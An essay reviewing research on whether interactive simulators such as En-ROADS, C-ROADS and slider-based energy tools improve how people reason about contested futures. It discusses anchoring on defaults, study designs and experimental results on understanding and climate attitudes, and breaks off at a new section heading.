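# Do interactive simulators change how people reason about contested futures?

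## What interactive simulators are and what they are supposed to improve

An interactive simulator is a computer model that lets a user change an input, usually by dragging a slider, and see at once how the outputs change. Governments, universities and non-profit groups publish simulators for questions about the long-run future, such as how warm the planet will get, how a country might supply its energy, and how fast AI will improve. These futures are contested, meaning that informed people disagree about the facts, the causes or what would count as a good outcome. People who build simulators hope that those who use one will reason better about the question than those who only read about it. The opposite worry is that users mostly absorb the numbers that the builders put in.

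### A session with En-ROADS

En-ROADS is a climate simulator that runs in a web browser. The non-profit Climate Interactive develops it with the MIT Sloan School of Management and the modelling firm Ventana Systems. According to Climate Interactive's *The En‑ROADS Climate Solutions Simulator*, it has over 1.5 million users. The screen has graphs at the top, sliders at the bottom, and a prominent figure for the rise in global temperature by 2100, which started at 3.3°C in the April 2026 version.

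*Energy Subsidies and Taxes* (Dianati and Chikofsky, 2026) describes a short session with that version. The user cuts the subsidies for coal, oil and natural gas from 30, 20 and 30 percent of each fuel's cost to zero. In the model, warming in 2100 falls by about 0.1°C, fine-particle pollution from energy falls by roughly 12 percent, and by 2036 governments spend some $800 billion a year less. A carbon price of $19 a ton has a similar effect on temperature. The user then raises the subsidy for renewables from 25 to 80 percent of their cost, which lowers warming by another 0.1°C. The higher subsidy uses about $11 trillion of the savings, leaving governments about $4 trillion better off by 2050.

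These are small numbers for large policies, and teaching users this is much of the tool's purpose. Climate Interactive's *En-ROADS Dynamics* explains the main reasons. Only about 6 percent of the world's energy infrastructure changes each year, so new wind farms can replace old coal plants only as those plants retire. Cheap renewables also lower the price of energy, so people use more of it. Clean sources also compete with one another. A high subsidy for renewables lowers the temperature by 0.10°C and a huge breakthrough in a new zero-carbon source lowers it by 0.16°C, but the two together lower it by 0.23°C rather than 0.26°C.

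The subsidy sliders are levers, which are controls that set a policy or a choice. Other inputs are assumptions, which describe how the world works and which nobody in the model chooses. *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports a run of En-ROADS that assumed AI eventually adds 25 percent to world output. This raised warming in 2100 from 3.3°C to 3.6°C, an increase about three times as large as the reduction from ending all fossil fuel subsidies.

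The interface can blur the line between levers and assumptions. Population growth looks like an assumption, but Climate Interactive suggests that users might explore lower growth through the empowerment of women in developing countries, which makes it something like a policy. The slider for new zero-carbon energy includes a "Breakthrough" setting, which a government cannot simply bring about through policy.

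Every control has a default, the value it has when the user first sees it. The default carbon price is $5 a ton, which Climate Interactive's *Model Assumptions* described in 2023 as the current global average. Together, the defaults produce the Baseline Scenario, the future in which present conditions neither strengthen nor weaken. Climate Interactive's *En-ROADS Baseline Scenario* calls it a reasonable starting point for tests and "not a forecast of what is most likely to happen".

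Users cannot change the model structure, which is the set of equations and categories behind the controls. Climate Interactive's *The Science Behind Our Simulators* describes the eighteen linked submodels of En-ROADS, which simulate the energy and climate system in 45-day steps from 1990 to 2100. Many climate-economy models search for the cheapest path to a target on the assumption that everyone foresees the future perfectly. En-ROADS instead uses rules for how people and firms decide with limited information, and calculates the results.

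The simulator shows the user the temperature and about 180 graphs, and its advanced controls include about 250 parameters, according to *Designing for impact* (Kapmeier, Jones and Sterman, 2026). A scenario is one complete set of inputs together with the future that the model derives from it. In *1.5°C—What will it take?*, Johnston (2025) built a scenario that ends the century at 1.5°C. It requires a carbon price of at least $250 a ton and the retirement of coal plants at 10 percent a year, about ten times the 2024 rate. Johnston left climate sensitivity, the warming that follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide, at its default of 3.0°C.

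### Other kinds of simulator

En-ROADS comes out of system dynamics, a way of modelling feedbacks and delays that goes back to Jay Forrester's work at MIT in the 1950s (MIT Sloan, 2025). Its predecessor C-ROADS, in use since 2008, adds up countries' emission pledges. Groups use it in the World Climate Simulation, a role-play in which participants represent major countries and regions at a mock UN negotiation (Climate Interactive, *En-ROADS Workshop facilitator guide*, 2022).

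In a pathway calculator, the user assembles a whole plan. The British government's my2050, for instance, let members of the public build a national energy system that would meet an emissions target. Tools for policy analysts are drier and require more of their users. In CPAT, a model for comparing climate policies, a user who wants to test an emissions trading scheme must first estimate the permit price and then impose it, according to the *User Guide and Climate Policies in CPAT*.

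Some related tools let people inspect a model's results without changing its inputs. In Resources for the Future's *Social Cost of Carbon Explorer*, a user picks a year and sees how estimates of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide are distributed across 10,000 model runs. En-ROADS draws a single line for each scenario, so it doesn't show a range of results or how often each occurs.

In participatory modelling, which developed largely in environmental planning, people affected by a decision help build the model or run it together. Explorable explanations, which the designer Bret Victor described in 2011, are articles that contain a working model. The newest group is forecasting models whose settings the public can adjust, such as the AI Futures Model, which uses assumptions about AI research to calculate estimated dates for future capabilities.

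### Three sources of disagreement

Suppose three people reject a carbon price of $100 a ton. The first would rather have cheap energy now than a cooler world in 2100, which is a disagreement about values. The second expects world population to peak early and emissions to fall with it, which is a disagreement about the size of an input. The third doubts that companies respond to prices the way they do in the model's equations, which is a disagreement about cause and effect. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* draws much the same distinctions. It defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on the right model of a system, the probabilities of its key variables, or how to weigh the possible outcomes.

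Sliders are best suited to disagreements about the size of an input, such as the world's population in 2100. Even then, users can only choose values within the slider's range. The population slider in C-ROADS has run from 9.0 to 11.4 billion since October 2024, with a default of 10.2 billion, according to Climate Interactive's *C-ROADS User Guide*. A demographer who expects 8.5 billion therefore cannot enter that figure.

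Users' values come through less clearly, because a lever shows which policy a user picked but not why. Johnston gave nuclear power only a modest subsidy, mainly because it lacks the cost advantages of wind and solar. Someone who opposes nuclear power on principle might leave the slider in the same place, and the two scenarios wouldn't show that their reasons differed. En-ROADS also has no control for how much a life saved in 2100 should count against a higher energy bill in 2035, so users weigh the two in their heads while they look at the graphs.

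Users mostly cannot express disagreements about causes through a simulator's controls, though there are exceptions. En-ROADS has a switch labelled "Climate change slows economic growth". With the switch on, warming damages the economy, and the smaller economy burns less fuel, which prevents some of the warming. A user who rejects this chain can turn it off, or choose another published estimate of the damage. The choice matters a good deal. *En-ROADS and C-ROADS June 2023* (2023) reports that introducing this effect was the main reason the model's baseline temperature for 2100 fell by 0.3°C.

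En-ROADS does not directly model the possibility that AI will speed up the invention of climate technology. Climate Interactive's *Data centers and artificial intelligence in En-ROADS* advises users who expect this effect to imitate it by moving the sliders for energy efficiency and technological breakthroughs. They can produce the result they expect this way, but they have to assume that AI causes it.

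### The case for simulators

The argument that simulators improve reasoning has four premises:

1. Changing an input shows the user its consequences.
2. Seeing the consequences corrects the user's picture of the system.
3. A better picture of the system leads to better forecasts and better choices.
4. A model that several people share shows them where they disagree.

Kapmeier and colleagues describe how a workshop should produce the correction. Participants say what they expect before they run a scenario, then compare the result with their expectation and discuss the difference. Someone who expected a subsidy for renewables to reduce the century's warming by a whole degree, and who sees a reduction of a tenth of a degree, has a reason to ask what happens to the old coal plants. A written report could contain the same fact, but people can read it without first committing to a guess.

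A simulator shows only what happens in its model. If the model's structure is wrong, users who learn it well will learn something false. En-ROADS's developers compare its results with the historical record since 1990 and with the projections of larger models. The historical comparison is the stronger test, because models can agree about the future and all be wrong in the same way.

Of the improvements simulators might bring, better forecasting is the hardest to infer from better understanding, and the makers of En-ROADS do not really claim it. Siegel, Campbell and colleagues, in *En-ROADS Technical Reference*, describe the simulator as a basis for group conversations and "not intended as a tool for prediction or projections". A person may understand that energy infrastructure is replaced slowly and still be far too sure of a particular temperature for 2100. Forecasting also requires calibration,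 the match between the probabilities people state and how often the events happen, and a session that returns one temperature for each set of inputs gives little practice in it. It is more plausible that simulators improve people's choices, at least when a bad choice rests on a mistake about which policies have the most effect.

People can use a shared model to find out where they disagree if its controls represent the points in dispute. Two officials make progress, for example, when they learn that they differ only over population growth. But if one of them distrusts the equations, or cares more about energy bills than about the next century, they may adjust the sliders without ever finding the source of their disagreement.

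### The case against

The opposing argument needs three premises:

1. Users' final answers depend on where the controls start.
2. The starting positions do not deserve that much influence.
3. The influence lasts after the user has closed the tool.

Any such dependence comes from the user. A given set of slider positions in En-ROADS produces the same future whatever the order of the moves, as Climate Interactive's help page *En-ROADS Dynamics* confirms. But people may choose a carbon price by dragging the slider up from $5 until the figure feels high enough, and they might have stopped somewhere else if the slider had started at $100.

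Some influence from the default value is reasonable. A user who has never thought about world population does well to stay near 10.2 billion, because the figure comes from United Nations projections and is better evidence than a guess. Anchoring here means a stronger pull toward the starting value than that value justifies as evidence. To demonstrate anchoring, researchers therefore have to show both that people end up near the default and that they should have moved further from it.

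Users have little reason to be swayed by some defaults. Climate Interactive judged the effect of AI on productivity in the wider economy highly uncertain, so it set the effect to zero in the baseline, while noting that many people expect productivity to rise. The zero is a convention, but a user who leaves it unchanged unintentionally adopts a rather unusual view of AI. Defaults also change when modellers change their methods. In December 2020, the baseline warming for 2100 fell from 4.1°C to 3.6°C. Climate Interactive (2020) listed among the reasons a new definition of the pre-industrial temperature from which the model measures warming, so that part of the drop reflected no new information about the climate.

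A slider's range might also influence what people choose. The carbon price slider stops at $250 a ton, and Climate Interactive calls its choice of ranges "somewhat subjective". By choosing the range, the designers also set the midpoint, which is an obvious choice for someone looking for a moderate policy.

Whether a default's influence lasts matters most when a simulator is used for education. If a user's estimate returns to what it was within a day, the default has done little harm to that person's thinking. But if a government collects the finished scenarios as a record of what the public wants, the default's influence enters that record as soon as the user submits, even if it fades later.

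Both arguments could be right about the same person. Someone could correctly learn that subsidies for renewables do less than expected and also come away with a carbon price influenced too much by the $5 on the screen. Evidence that people learn from a simulator is therefore not evidence against anchoring.

### Pre/post studies and active controls

The simplest way to test a simulator is a pre/post study, which surveys the same people before and after a session and has no comparison group. *Interactive simulation with En-ROADS spurs climate action among decision-makers* (Rooney-Varga, Cheney and colleagues, 2026) uses this design. It also mentions the proposal that interactive simulations teach people more effectively than traditional ways of communicating risk. A pre/post study cannot show whether this is true, because everyone in it used the simulator.

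Treating the change in a pre/post study as the effect of the session assumes that people's answers would have stayed the same without it. *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality*, a pre/post study of doctoral students, states this assumption. It can fail if, for example, a heat wave between the surveys raises concern about the climate. People may also do better on a test because they have seen the questions before, a weakness that *Simulation based virtual learning environment in medical genetics counseling* acknowledges in its own design.

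A further difficulty remains even if the assumption holds. An En-ROADS workshop contains a good deal besides the sliders: facts about energy, a facilitator who explains them, and other participants with opinions. If the effects simply add up, the average change in a pre/post study is

change = r + c + s + m

where r stands for repeated questions and outside events, c for the content, s for the social setting, and m for moving the controls oneself. The study measures only the sum. A large change is compatible with an m of zero, in which case a good lecture with the same graphs would have done as well.

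A comparison group that receives nothing removes r. To remove c and s too, researchers need an active control group that gets the same information in another form, such as screenshots or text, with the same facilitator and discussion time. If researchers assign people to the two groups at random, the difference between the groups' average changes estimates m. *Interactive Video Simulation for Remote Healthcare Learning* describes a related design from nursing education. Pairs of students completed one interactive and one video simulation, in varying order, with a stroke patient in one and a patient with chest pain in the other, so each student tried both formats without seeing the same case twice.

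Active controls are harder to build than they sound because the researcher has to choose which screenshots the control group sees. If the researcher picks the ten most instructive scenarios, the control group sees all of them, while people using the simulator may miss many of them. One remedy is to show each member of the control group a recording of a simulator user's session, so that both see the same scenarios but only the user decides what to try next.

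This kind of active control still doesn't show whether users anchor on the baseline, because the screenshots or recordings would normally start from the same baseline as the simulator. To measure how much a default influences users, researchers have to give everyone the working tool, randomly assign different starting positions, and ask for users' own estimates again some time after the session.

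## Whether moving the controls teaches more than seeing the results

Here, understanding a system means being able to answer questions about it that nobody has already answered for you. Someone who has watched En-ROADS lower the century's warming by 0.10°C after a high subsidy for renewables can repeat that number from memory without understanding the model. If they do understand it, they can also predict that a second clean energy source would lower warming by less than it would alone, because the two sources compete.

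Feeling that one understands something is different from understanding it. Researchers measure the feeling by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "On the whole, it was easy to understand the information". A simulator could plausibly raise this feeling without improving understanding, because every movement of a slider produces a result, and a user can learn to lower the simulated temperature without being able to explain why it falls.

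### Sliders against four fixed scenarios

*Are Interactive Web-Tools for Environmental Scenario Visualization Worth the Effort?* (Xexakis and Trutnevyte, 2019) tested both kinds of understanding in a Swiss experiment. It compared a slider tool with a web page showing four fixed scenarios, both about Switzerland's electricity supply in 2035.

The slider tool had 13 controls, twelve for sources such as hydropower dams, solar cells, gas plants and imports, and one for saving electricity. Users had to reach 70 terawatt-hours a year, the expected demand. Seven thermometers showed how every change affected the climate, local air pollution, water, landscape, accidents, cost and reliability of supply. A simple model added up the electricity from each source and assigned a fixed amount of each impact to every unit from that source.

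The four fixed scenarios were screenshots of the same tool, each with a title and a very short storyline. Both groups therefore saw the same kind of information in the same graphic style.

In May 2018 the researchers recruited 336 adults in German-speaking Switzerland, none of whom worked or studied in the energy sector, and excluded 23 for careless answers. They had randomly assigned 156 of the remaining 313 to the slider group and 157 to the other. Participants explored their website for two or three minutes, then marked seven statements as true, false or "don't know" with the website still open. One statement was "Every electricity supply scenario for 2035 includes small hydropower".

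| Average result | Slider tool | Four fixed scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 7 | 3.54 | 4.03 |
| Wrong answers, out of 7 | 2.10 | 1.57 |
| Self-reported understanding, from 6 to 42 | 25.88 | 26.64 |
| Self-reported trust, from 7 to 49 | 32.62 | 32.56 |
| Self-reported engagement, from 7 to 49 | 31.76 | 31.55 |
| Seconds on the website, quiz included | 366 | 339 |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. The gap in correct answers is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Both groups chose "don't know" about 1.4 times on average, so the slider users got fewer answers right because they were wrong more often, not because they were more hesitant. Excluding "don't know" responses, 63 percent of the slider group's answers were right, compared with 72 percent in the other group and the 50 percent expected from guessing.

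Judging by their ratings, the slider users seem not to have noticed that they were doing worse. The factors that correlated with a feeling of understanding also differed between the groups. Slider users who more often followed electricity topics in the media felt that they understood more (a correlation of 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect match), but they scored hardly any better on the quiz (0.05). Skill at using websites correlated with both the feeling (0.26) and the score (0.32) among readers of the fixed scenarios, but among slider users it correlated only with the score (0.21, compared with 0.02 for the feeling).

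Xexakis and Trutnevyte suggest that overloaded users fell back on what they already believed about electricity, possibly without realising it. This would explain why people familiar with the subject felt confident, but it remains a guess because the researchers did not record how anyone used the sliders. Also, only one of these correlations, between website skill and felt understanding, differed between the groups by a statistically significant amount.

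### Six minutes and an awkward quiz

The slider users may have had too little time. They spent about six minutes on the website, including the quiz, and had to learn the controls and then work out how 13 options affected seven impacts. With an hour, they might have done better than the other group.

The data offer only a little support for the idea that lack of time held back the slider users. People who stayed longer scored higher, but the link was no stronger for the sliders (0.29) than for the fixed scenarios (0.37), as it should have been if time had been a particular problem for slider users. These are also only correlations, and careful people probably both take longer and make fewer mistakes. Xexakis and Trutnevyte point out that in some earlier studies with better results for interactive tools, people had studied the material for at least a few hours. Their own result applies to people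 who open a public tool at home and try it alone, and it is little evidence about a long workshop with a facilitator.

The other objection is that the quiz may have favored readers of the fixed scenarios, who could find the answers by looking across four pictures, while slider users had to build the scenarios themselves. The item scores in Xexakis and Trutnevyte's supplement show how much this may have mattered. One item stated that the impact on local air pollution is low in any scenario. This must be false, because the top of each thermometer marked the highest value that any combination could reach. Readers only had to notice one picture with a high reading, but slider users had to work out which source pollutes and turn it up. On this item, 62 percent of readers and 42 percent of slider users answered correctly, a difference that accounts for about two fifths of the total gap between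 the groups.

The groups did about equally well, at 72 and 68 percent, when one example was enough to settle whether a statement was true, as with the statement that some scenario meets demand without imports or nuclear power. Slider users did slightly better on the accident risks of gas plants, although that difference could be chance. But they also did worse on the statements about all-renewable supply and electricity savings, even though the wording told them which sliders to move.

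So the quiz mostly measured how well people could find things out with the website in front of them. A test of what they remembered a week later might have favoured the sliders. But a simulator is meant to let people find things out by experiment, and the quiz questions were ones a curious citizen might well ask. The people who could run any experiment they liked answered fewer of them correctly.

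A more serious problem is that the fixed group had an advantage besides the format. The researchers had chosen its four scenarios to cover a wide range of technologies and impacts, and had added the storylines, while slider users saw whatever scenarios they happened to build. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of moving the controls from the effect of an expert's selection. If each person in the fixed group had instead seen four screenshots from a slider user's session, the sliders might have come out ahead. This matters to anyone who wants to know whether moving a slider helps people learn, though not to a ministry deciding whether to publish a slider tool or four well-chosen pictures.

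The Swiss model also gave users little to discover, because doubling wind power doubled its impacts, with no delays or feedbacks. En-ROADS has many of both, so its users can discover more by experimenting but can also get confused more easily. The Swiss result could therefore underestimate or overestimate how much En-ROADS users learn.

### Other comparisons of interactive and fixed formats

Earlier experiments, which Xexakis and Trutnevyte review, had mixed results. Two from 2011 tested pictographs, grids of icons that represent a medical risk. Ancker and colleagues found that people understood the risk equally well with interactive and fixed versions. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues found signs that the interactive version lowered understanding and took more mental effort.

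Blasch and colleagues (2017) found that people with an interactive web tool were clearly better than people with educational slides at identifying the household appliance with the lowest lifetime cost. Xexakis and Trutnevyte attribute the contrast with their own findings partly to the simpler task, which involved comparing one or two quantities rather than seven. This explanation is reasonable, though they arrived at it after seeing the results. Another possibility is that the tool did the arithmetic for its users, so they could choose the right appliance without understanding lifetime costs any better than before.

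The remaining two comparisons are less informative about understanding. Jeanneret and colleagues (2014) found that Australians had more consistent preferences about energy after using an online scenario builder than after reading a table of information. But consistent preferences can rest on a mistake, and the study did not measure understanding quantitatively. Volken and colleagues (2018) found that, even with hours to study the material, people felt about as satisfied and as sure they had understood with a Swiss scenario builder as with paper factsheets.

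Newer experiments on financial simulators are mostly discouraging. In *Testing an Investment Simulation Tool*, Knebel-Seitz (2026) studied a simplified version of the tools that online brokers offer their clients. Many people found even this version hard to understand, and only those who understood it learned anything about its subject. These people might also have learned from a leaflet. The tool initially increased participants' motivation to deal with saving and investing, but in the medium term it rather discouraged them from doing more.

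*Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions?* (Lejarraga, Ranganathan and Wulff, 2024) reports four online studies in which 3,804 people divided money between a safe deposit and a risky stock. Some first used a risk simulator, in which they chose a split, ran it as often as they liked and watched the simulated returns build up into a chart. In the first two studies, other groups used a written description, a finished graph of the possible returns, or a tool that produced one return at a time. A control group used none of these.

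Kaufmann and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who used such a simulator understood the risk more accurately and invested more in the stock. Lejarraga and colleagues planned for two and a half times as many people in each group and did not find the effect. In their first study, newcomers who had used the simulator put 53 percent of their money in the stock, against 52 percent in the control group. Neither the simulator nor the other tools changed how people saw the risk, compared with having no tool.

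This last result needs some caution because participants answered questions about the risk only after they had all invested for at least 20 rounds and seen their returns. They may all have learned the same thing from that practice, which could have hidden an earlier difference. But the practice cannot explain why newcomers who had used different tools already made similar investments in their first round.

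Few studies of En-ROADS directly compare moving the controls with seeing the results. MIT Sloan's *En-ROADS and C-ROADS in the Literature* lists a 2026 preprint by Fischer, Boschert and colleagues that compares graph-based and animated environments for learning about climate dynamics with the simulator. It covers learning, motivation and metacognition (people's awareness of their own thinking, including how well they judge what they have understood). Because it compares two kinds of display, it bears more on how a simulator should look than on whether people need to move its controls. Landmann and colleagues' 2024 experiment with En-ROADS examines how people rate climate policies, which has more to do with attitudes.

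### Explorable explanations

Articles with a working model inside them are meant to combine an author's selection with a reader's freedom to experiment. Victor (2011) named the idea in *Explorable Explanations*. One of the essay's examples analyzes Proposition 21, a California proposal to charge car owners an extra $18 a year to fund state parks. Readers can drag the $18 up or down, or change who pays it, and the next paragraph updates to show the new budget and whether it would keep the parks open.

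A second example reworks a textbook passage about a digital audio filter. A reader who changes the settings can discover that a formula in the text is only an approximation and find where it stops being accurate. Four fixed pictures probably wouldn't reveal this, because an author who chooses the examples also chooses which weaknesses readers see. Controls might therefore be worth including so that readers can check the author's claims, even if they teach the main points no better than pictures do.

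Victor cared most about this use. A 2024 postscript includes a mild complaint that people now apply the term to almost any article with interactive pictures, most of them made for teaching. The original idea was a written argument that readers could dispute by changing its models.

On teaching, Victor's essay is closer to the Swiss result than one might expect from an advocate of interactive documents. He writes that interactivity "is not really the point" and that the text has to work as an ordinary article for a reader who touches nothing. He criticises widgets that leave users to figure everything out for themselves, and argues that "the author must guide the reader" before the reader can respond with questions. Victor gives examples but no experiments, so his claim is best read as a hypothesis.

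Poehls, Meuschke and colleagues (2025), in *Either Or*, came fairly close to testing whether moving the controls teaches more than seeing the results. They wrote an interactive article about why climate models are uncertain, with four small simulations, and made a twelve-minute video with the same storyline. In one simulation, readers dropped balls from a low height, where a crude model of falling matched reality, and then from 300 metres, where the model failed because it ignored air resistance. In another, they compared the same simulated fluid at two resolutions and watched the two versions diverge.

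The analysis covered 622 people, most of them from YouTube. On a 20-question quiz, article readers averaged 14.90 correct answers and video viewers 15.12, a difference well within what chance could produce. The groups also scored about the same among people who returned after a week. The median reader took 16.4 minutes and the median viewer 12.7. Readers clicked 90 times on average, and neither the number nor the frequency of their clicks had any measurable relation to their scores.

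This evidence against the controls is weaker than it looks. The study counted clicks on pop-up definitions and pictures together with clicks on the simulations, which could have hidden a benefit from the simulations alone. Poehls and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no group that read the same article without its interactive parts. They asked about specific details from the story and deliberately avoided questions that required people to apply what they had learned, where a simulation ought to help most.

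Another weakness favours the article. The researchers excluded anyone who finished in less than half the median time for their format, which removed about 20% of the article group but only about 5% of the video group. With everyone included, the video group would have clearly outperformed the article group, because people who rushed through the article did badly. The exclusion is defensible if the question is what attentive readers learn, but results meant to apply to a public website should include impatient readers too.

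### Predicting before seeing

In a different kind of interactive graphic, readers predict the data before seeing it. In the *New York Times* piece "You Draw It", readers drew a line to guess how the chance of attending college rises with parents' income, then saw the real line beside their own. Kim, Reinecke and Hullman (2017), in *Explaining the Gap*, tested whether predicting first helps people remember data.

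In one experiment, 378 online workers saw charts of the share of white, Black and Hispanic voters who voted Republican in 2008, at two income levels in Colorado and Connecticut. Some participants only examined the charts. Others also typed an explanation of what they saw. The rest first predicted the figures for one ethnic group by placing points on the chart, and then saw the true values next to their predictions. Some of this last group also explained in writing the gap between their predictions and the true values, and others received feedback on it. People who made no prediction retyped a general paragraph about US elections, so that everyone did a similar amount of work. After three minutes of puzzles about folded paper, all participants tried to reproduce the figures.

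Every technique beat plain viewing. The average error on each figure fell by 2.3 percentage points for people who only predicted, by 3.5 for those who predicted and received feedback, and by 4.1 for those who predicted and explained. It also fell by 3.5 points for people who only looked at the chart and wrote a few sentences explaining it, which shows that people can get a gain of this size without manipulating the graphic. The four techniques did not differ reliably from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that explaining is better than predicting.

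When Kim and colleagues repeated the test with the calorie content of fast food, which people already knew fairly well, they found no benefit from any technique. With unfamiliar data on blood sugar in mice, making a prediction helped only when people also explained the gap between their prediction and the data or received feedback on it. Predictions did not help when participants read the voting figures as text rather than charts, perhaps because nobody could see the gap at a glance. Text readers still recalled individual figures more accurately overall than chart readers, by an average of 3.8 points, nearly as much as the best technique added to the charts. Predictions can also affect what people later remember. For 76 percent of the data points, people's recalled values erred in the same direction as their earlier guesses.

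All of this evidence concerns memory over a few minutes, which falls short of understanding as defined above. Hullman, Kay and colleagues (2017) came closer to testing understanding in *Imagining Replications*. They had people draw the results they would expect if researchers repeated an experiment, and this practice made participants better at predicting the results of repeating new experiments. In an older study by Stern and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues describe, people who constructed a line graph from stock data did better on a new problem with a similar structure than people who looked at a finished graph.

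The usual explanation is that people correct a faulty understanding of a system when they notice that it has failed. Making a prediction lets them see the failure, and explaining it makes them look for the cause. An experiment by Hegarty and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues also review, fits this explanation. People who tried to animate still pictures in their heads before watching the real animation understood the content better than people who only watched it.

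### What a guide adds to the controls

People can move a slider without first predicting the result. Sliders may even discourage prediction, since dragging a control takes less effort than working out what should happen. A user who drags a slider and reads off the new temperature learns a number, but without an earlier guess to compare it with, they may not notice that they had misunderstood the system.

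Unguided users also have trouble choosing what to try. The Swiss tool had 13 sliders that moved in steps of one percent. With 101 positions each, the sliders would allow about 10<sup>26</sup> combinations. The true number was smaller, because some existing power sources could not go below their present output, but it was still far too large for anyone to try more than a tiny fraction. A user who spends ten seconds on each scenario can try 36 in six minutes, and whether they learn anything from those depends on how they choose them.

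Some lessons require a particular set of runs. To discover that the effects of a renewables subsidy and a breakthrough in a new energy source overlap in En-ROADS, a user needs four runs: neither change, each one alone, and both. Someone who moves both sliders at once sees only the combined fall in temperature and can't tell how much each change contributed. A facilitator or written instructions can take the user through the four runs in order. Without guidance, a user has to suspect that the effects might not simply add together, and then work out which runs would test this.

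Four well-chosen screenshots with storylines can guide users without a human guide, and this may be the main reason they worked better than the sliders in Switzerland. Xexakis and Trutnevyte propose combining the formats, so that users first go through a few contrasting scenarios and then build their own.

But guidance alone is not always enough. Lejarraga and colleagues made everyone who used a tool try a fully safe investment, then a fully risky one and then a mixture before exploring freely. This sequence was sensible but made no difference. People did not have to predict the results, so the finding fits the idea that prediction matters more than guidance. However, this is only one task, and perhaps there was little left to learn about a choice between two investments.

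A guide who chooses the runs also decides what users won't see, so users lose some of the chance, which Victor valued, to catch the author in a mistake. Free exploration probably suits people who arrive with a question of their own. In the Swiss experiment, slider users who were more interested in electricity tended to spend longer on the website (a correlation of 0.22), while interest made almost no difference to the time people spent with the fixed scenarios (0.04). The more interested slider users did not score higher, but the quiz was made up of the researchers' questions, not their own.

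In En-ROADS workshops, participants say what they expect before each run. If they learn from the workshops, the cause could be the predictions, the facilitator, the controls or some mixture. An experiment with four groups could separate the effect of predicting from the effect of using the controls. Two groups would use the simulator, and two would watch recordings of other people's sessions. In each pair, one group would predict every result before seeing it. A week later, all four would answer new questions without the simulator. If the two predicting groups scored about the same, and better than the other two, the benefit would come from the predictions. A facilitator with printed graphs could then probably provide much of it.

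## How climate simulators change attitudes

The developers of En-ROADS and C-ROADS want people to act on climate change as well as understand it, so they also ask participants in their evaluations how worried they feel and what they intend to do. A shift in concern, support or intention is an attitude change, whether or not the person's reasoning has improved.

Suppose twenty people attend a session in a stifling room during a heat wave. The facilitator shows a photograph of a flooded city, and all twenty leave convinced that global emissions must fall steeply. They are right, but their reason is poor, because one hot afternoon is hardly evidence about the rest of the century. Someone then asks them what would happen to the amount of carbon dioxide in the air if emissions stopped growing but did not fall. The amount would keep rising, because emissions are about twice what plants, soils and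 oceans remove, but most of the twenty answer that it would level off.

If the twenty participants were asked only whether emissions should fall, this session would count as a complete success. But they might still accept a government's promise to hold emissions steady, and a cold winter might change their minds again.

### Before and after World Climate

In *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (2018), Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues surveyed people's attitudes and knowledge before and after 39 sessions of World Climate, the mock UN negotiation that uses C-ROADS. The sessions took place in eight countries and lasted one and a half to three hours.

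The facilitator opens with an overview of climate risks, the delegations negotiate their pledges, and the facilitator enters these into C-ROADS. In the researchers' experience, the first-round pledges always fall short, often leading to warming of about 3.3°C. Participants are often puzzled that the carbon dioxide in the air keeps rising even though emissions decline a little after 2040. The facilitator compares the atmosphere to a bathtub, which fills as long as water flows in faster than it drains, and shows maps of coastal cities at higher sea levels. Then the delegations negotiate again.

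Of the 2,042 participants, only 858 (42 percent) provided usable surveys both before and after. Rooney-Varga and colleagues converted the answers to scales from 0 to 1. The effect size in the last column is the average change divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary. The researchers treat 0.3 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| World Climate participants | Before | After | Effect size |
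|---|---|---|---|
| Know that humans cause climate change | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Know its likely impacts | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Understand how carbon dioxide accumulates | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Feel urgency | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Feel hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intend to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

The accumulation question in the table comes closest to a test of reasoning. The share of participants who answered it correctly rose from a third before the session to half afterwards, a real gain on a question that many well-educated adults get wrong. Some of those who answered correctly afterwards may simply have remembered the bathtub analogy.

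The attitude gains are small, though they look much larger when people are asked to judge the change themselves. When asked afterwards whether World Climate had changed their motivation to address climate change, 81 percent said it had increased. (The paper's headline figure of 95 percent includes another 14 percent whose motivation "stayed high".) But on the questions about specific intentions, which people answered both before and after, the average rose only from 0.81 to 0.85. Politeness may have inflated the 81 percent, since people had just spent two hours with a friendly facilitator.

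Rooney-Varga and colleagues argue that many participants started too near the top of the scales to rise much. Urgency rose by 0.86 standard deviations in the third of the sample that started with the least, and fell by 0.15 in the top third. Their explanation is probably partly right, but regression to the mean would produce a similar pattern. People whose first answers are unusually low or high, perhaps because of their mood that day, tend to give more typical answers the second time even if nothing has happened in between. The gain of 0.86 therefore probably overstates World Climate's effect on unconcerned people, though regression to the mean can't explain why the average for the whole sample rose.

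### Urgency, knowledge and the intention to act

People whose sense of urgency rose more also tended to report a larger rise in their intention to act (a standardised coefficient of 0.34). The same was true of hope, though the link was weaker (0.19). None of the three kinds of knowledge had a statistically significant link with intention. Rooney-Varga and colleagues take this as evidence against the information deficit model, the idea that people will act on climate change once they know enough about it.

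I would expect the link with knowledge to look weak in these data even if it were fairly strong.

 

Participants already scored 0.89 on knowledge of impacts before they started, so few of them could learn much, and the other two kinds of knowledge were each measured so narrowly that a lucky guess could change the score. Knowledge may also work indirectly, since people who learned more about impacts gained more urgency (0.28), and urgency was associated with intention. Because people reported their urgency and intentions on the same form, someone who left in a good mood could have rated both higher.

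Even so, the result is a reason to read the rest of this evidence cautiously. If people's intentions to act can rise without a matching rise in knowledge, greater willingness to act in a survey does not show that people understand more.

### People with different political values

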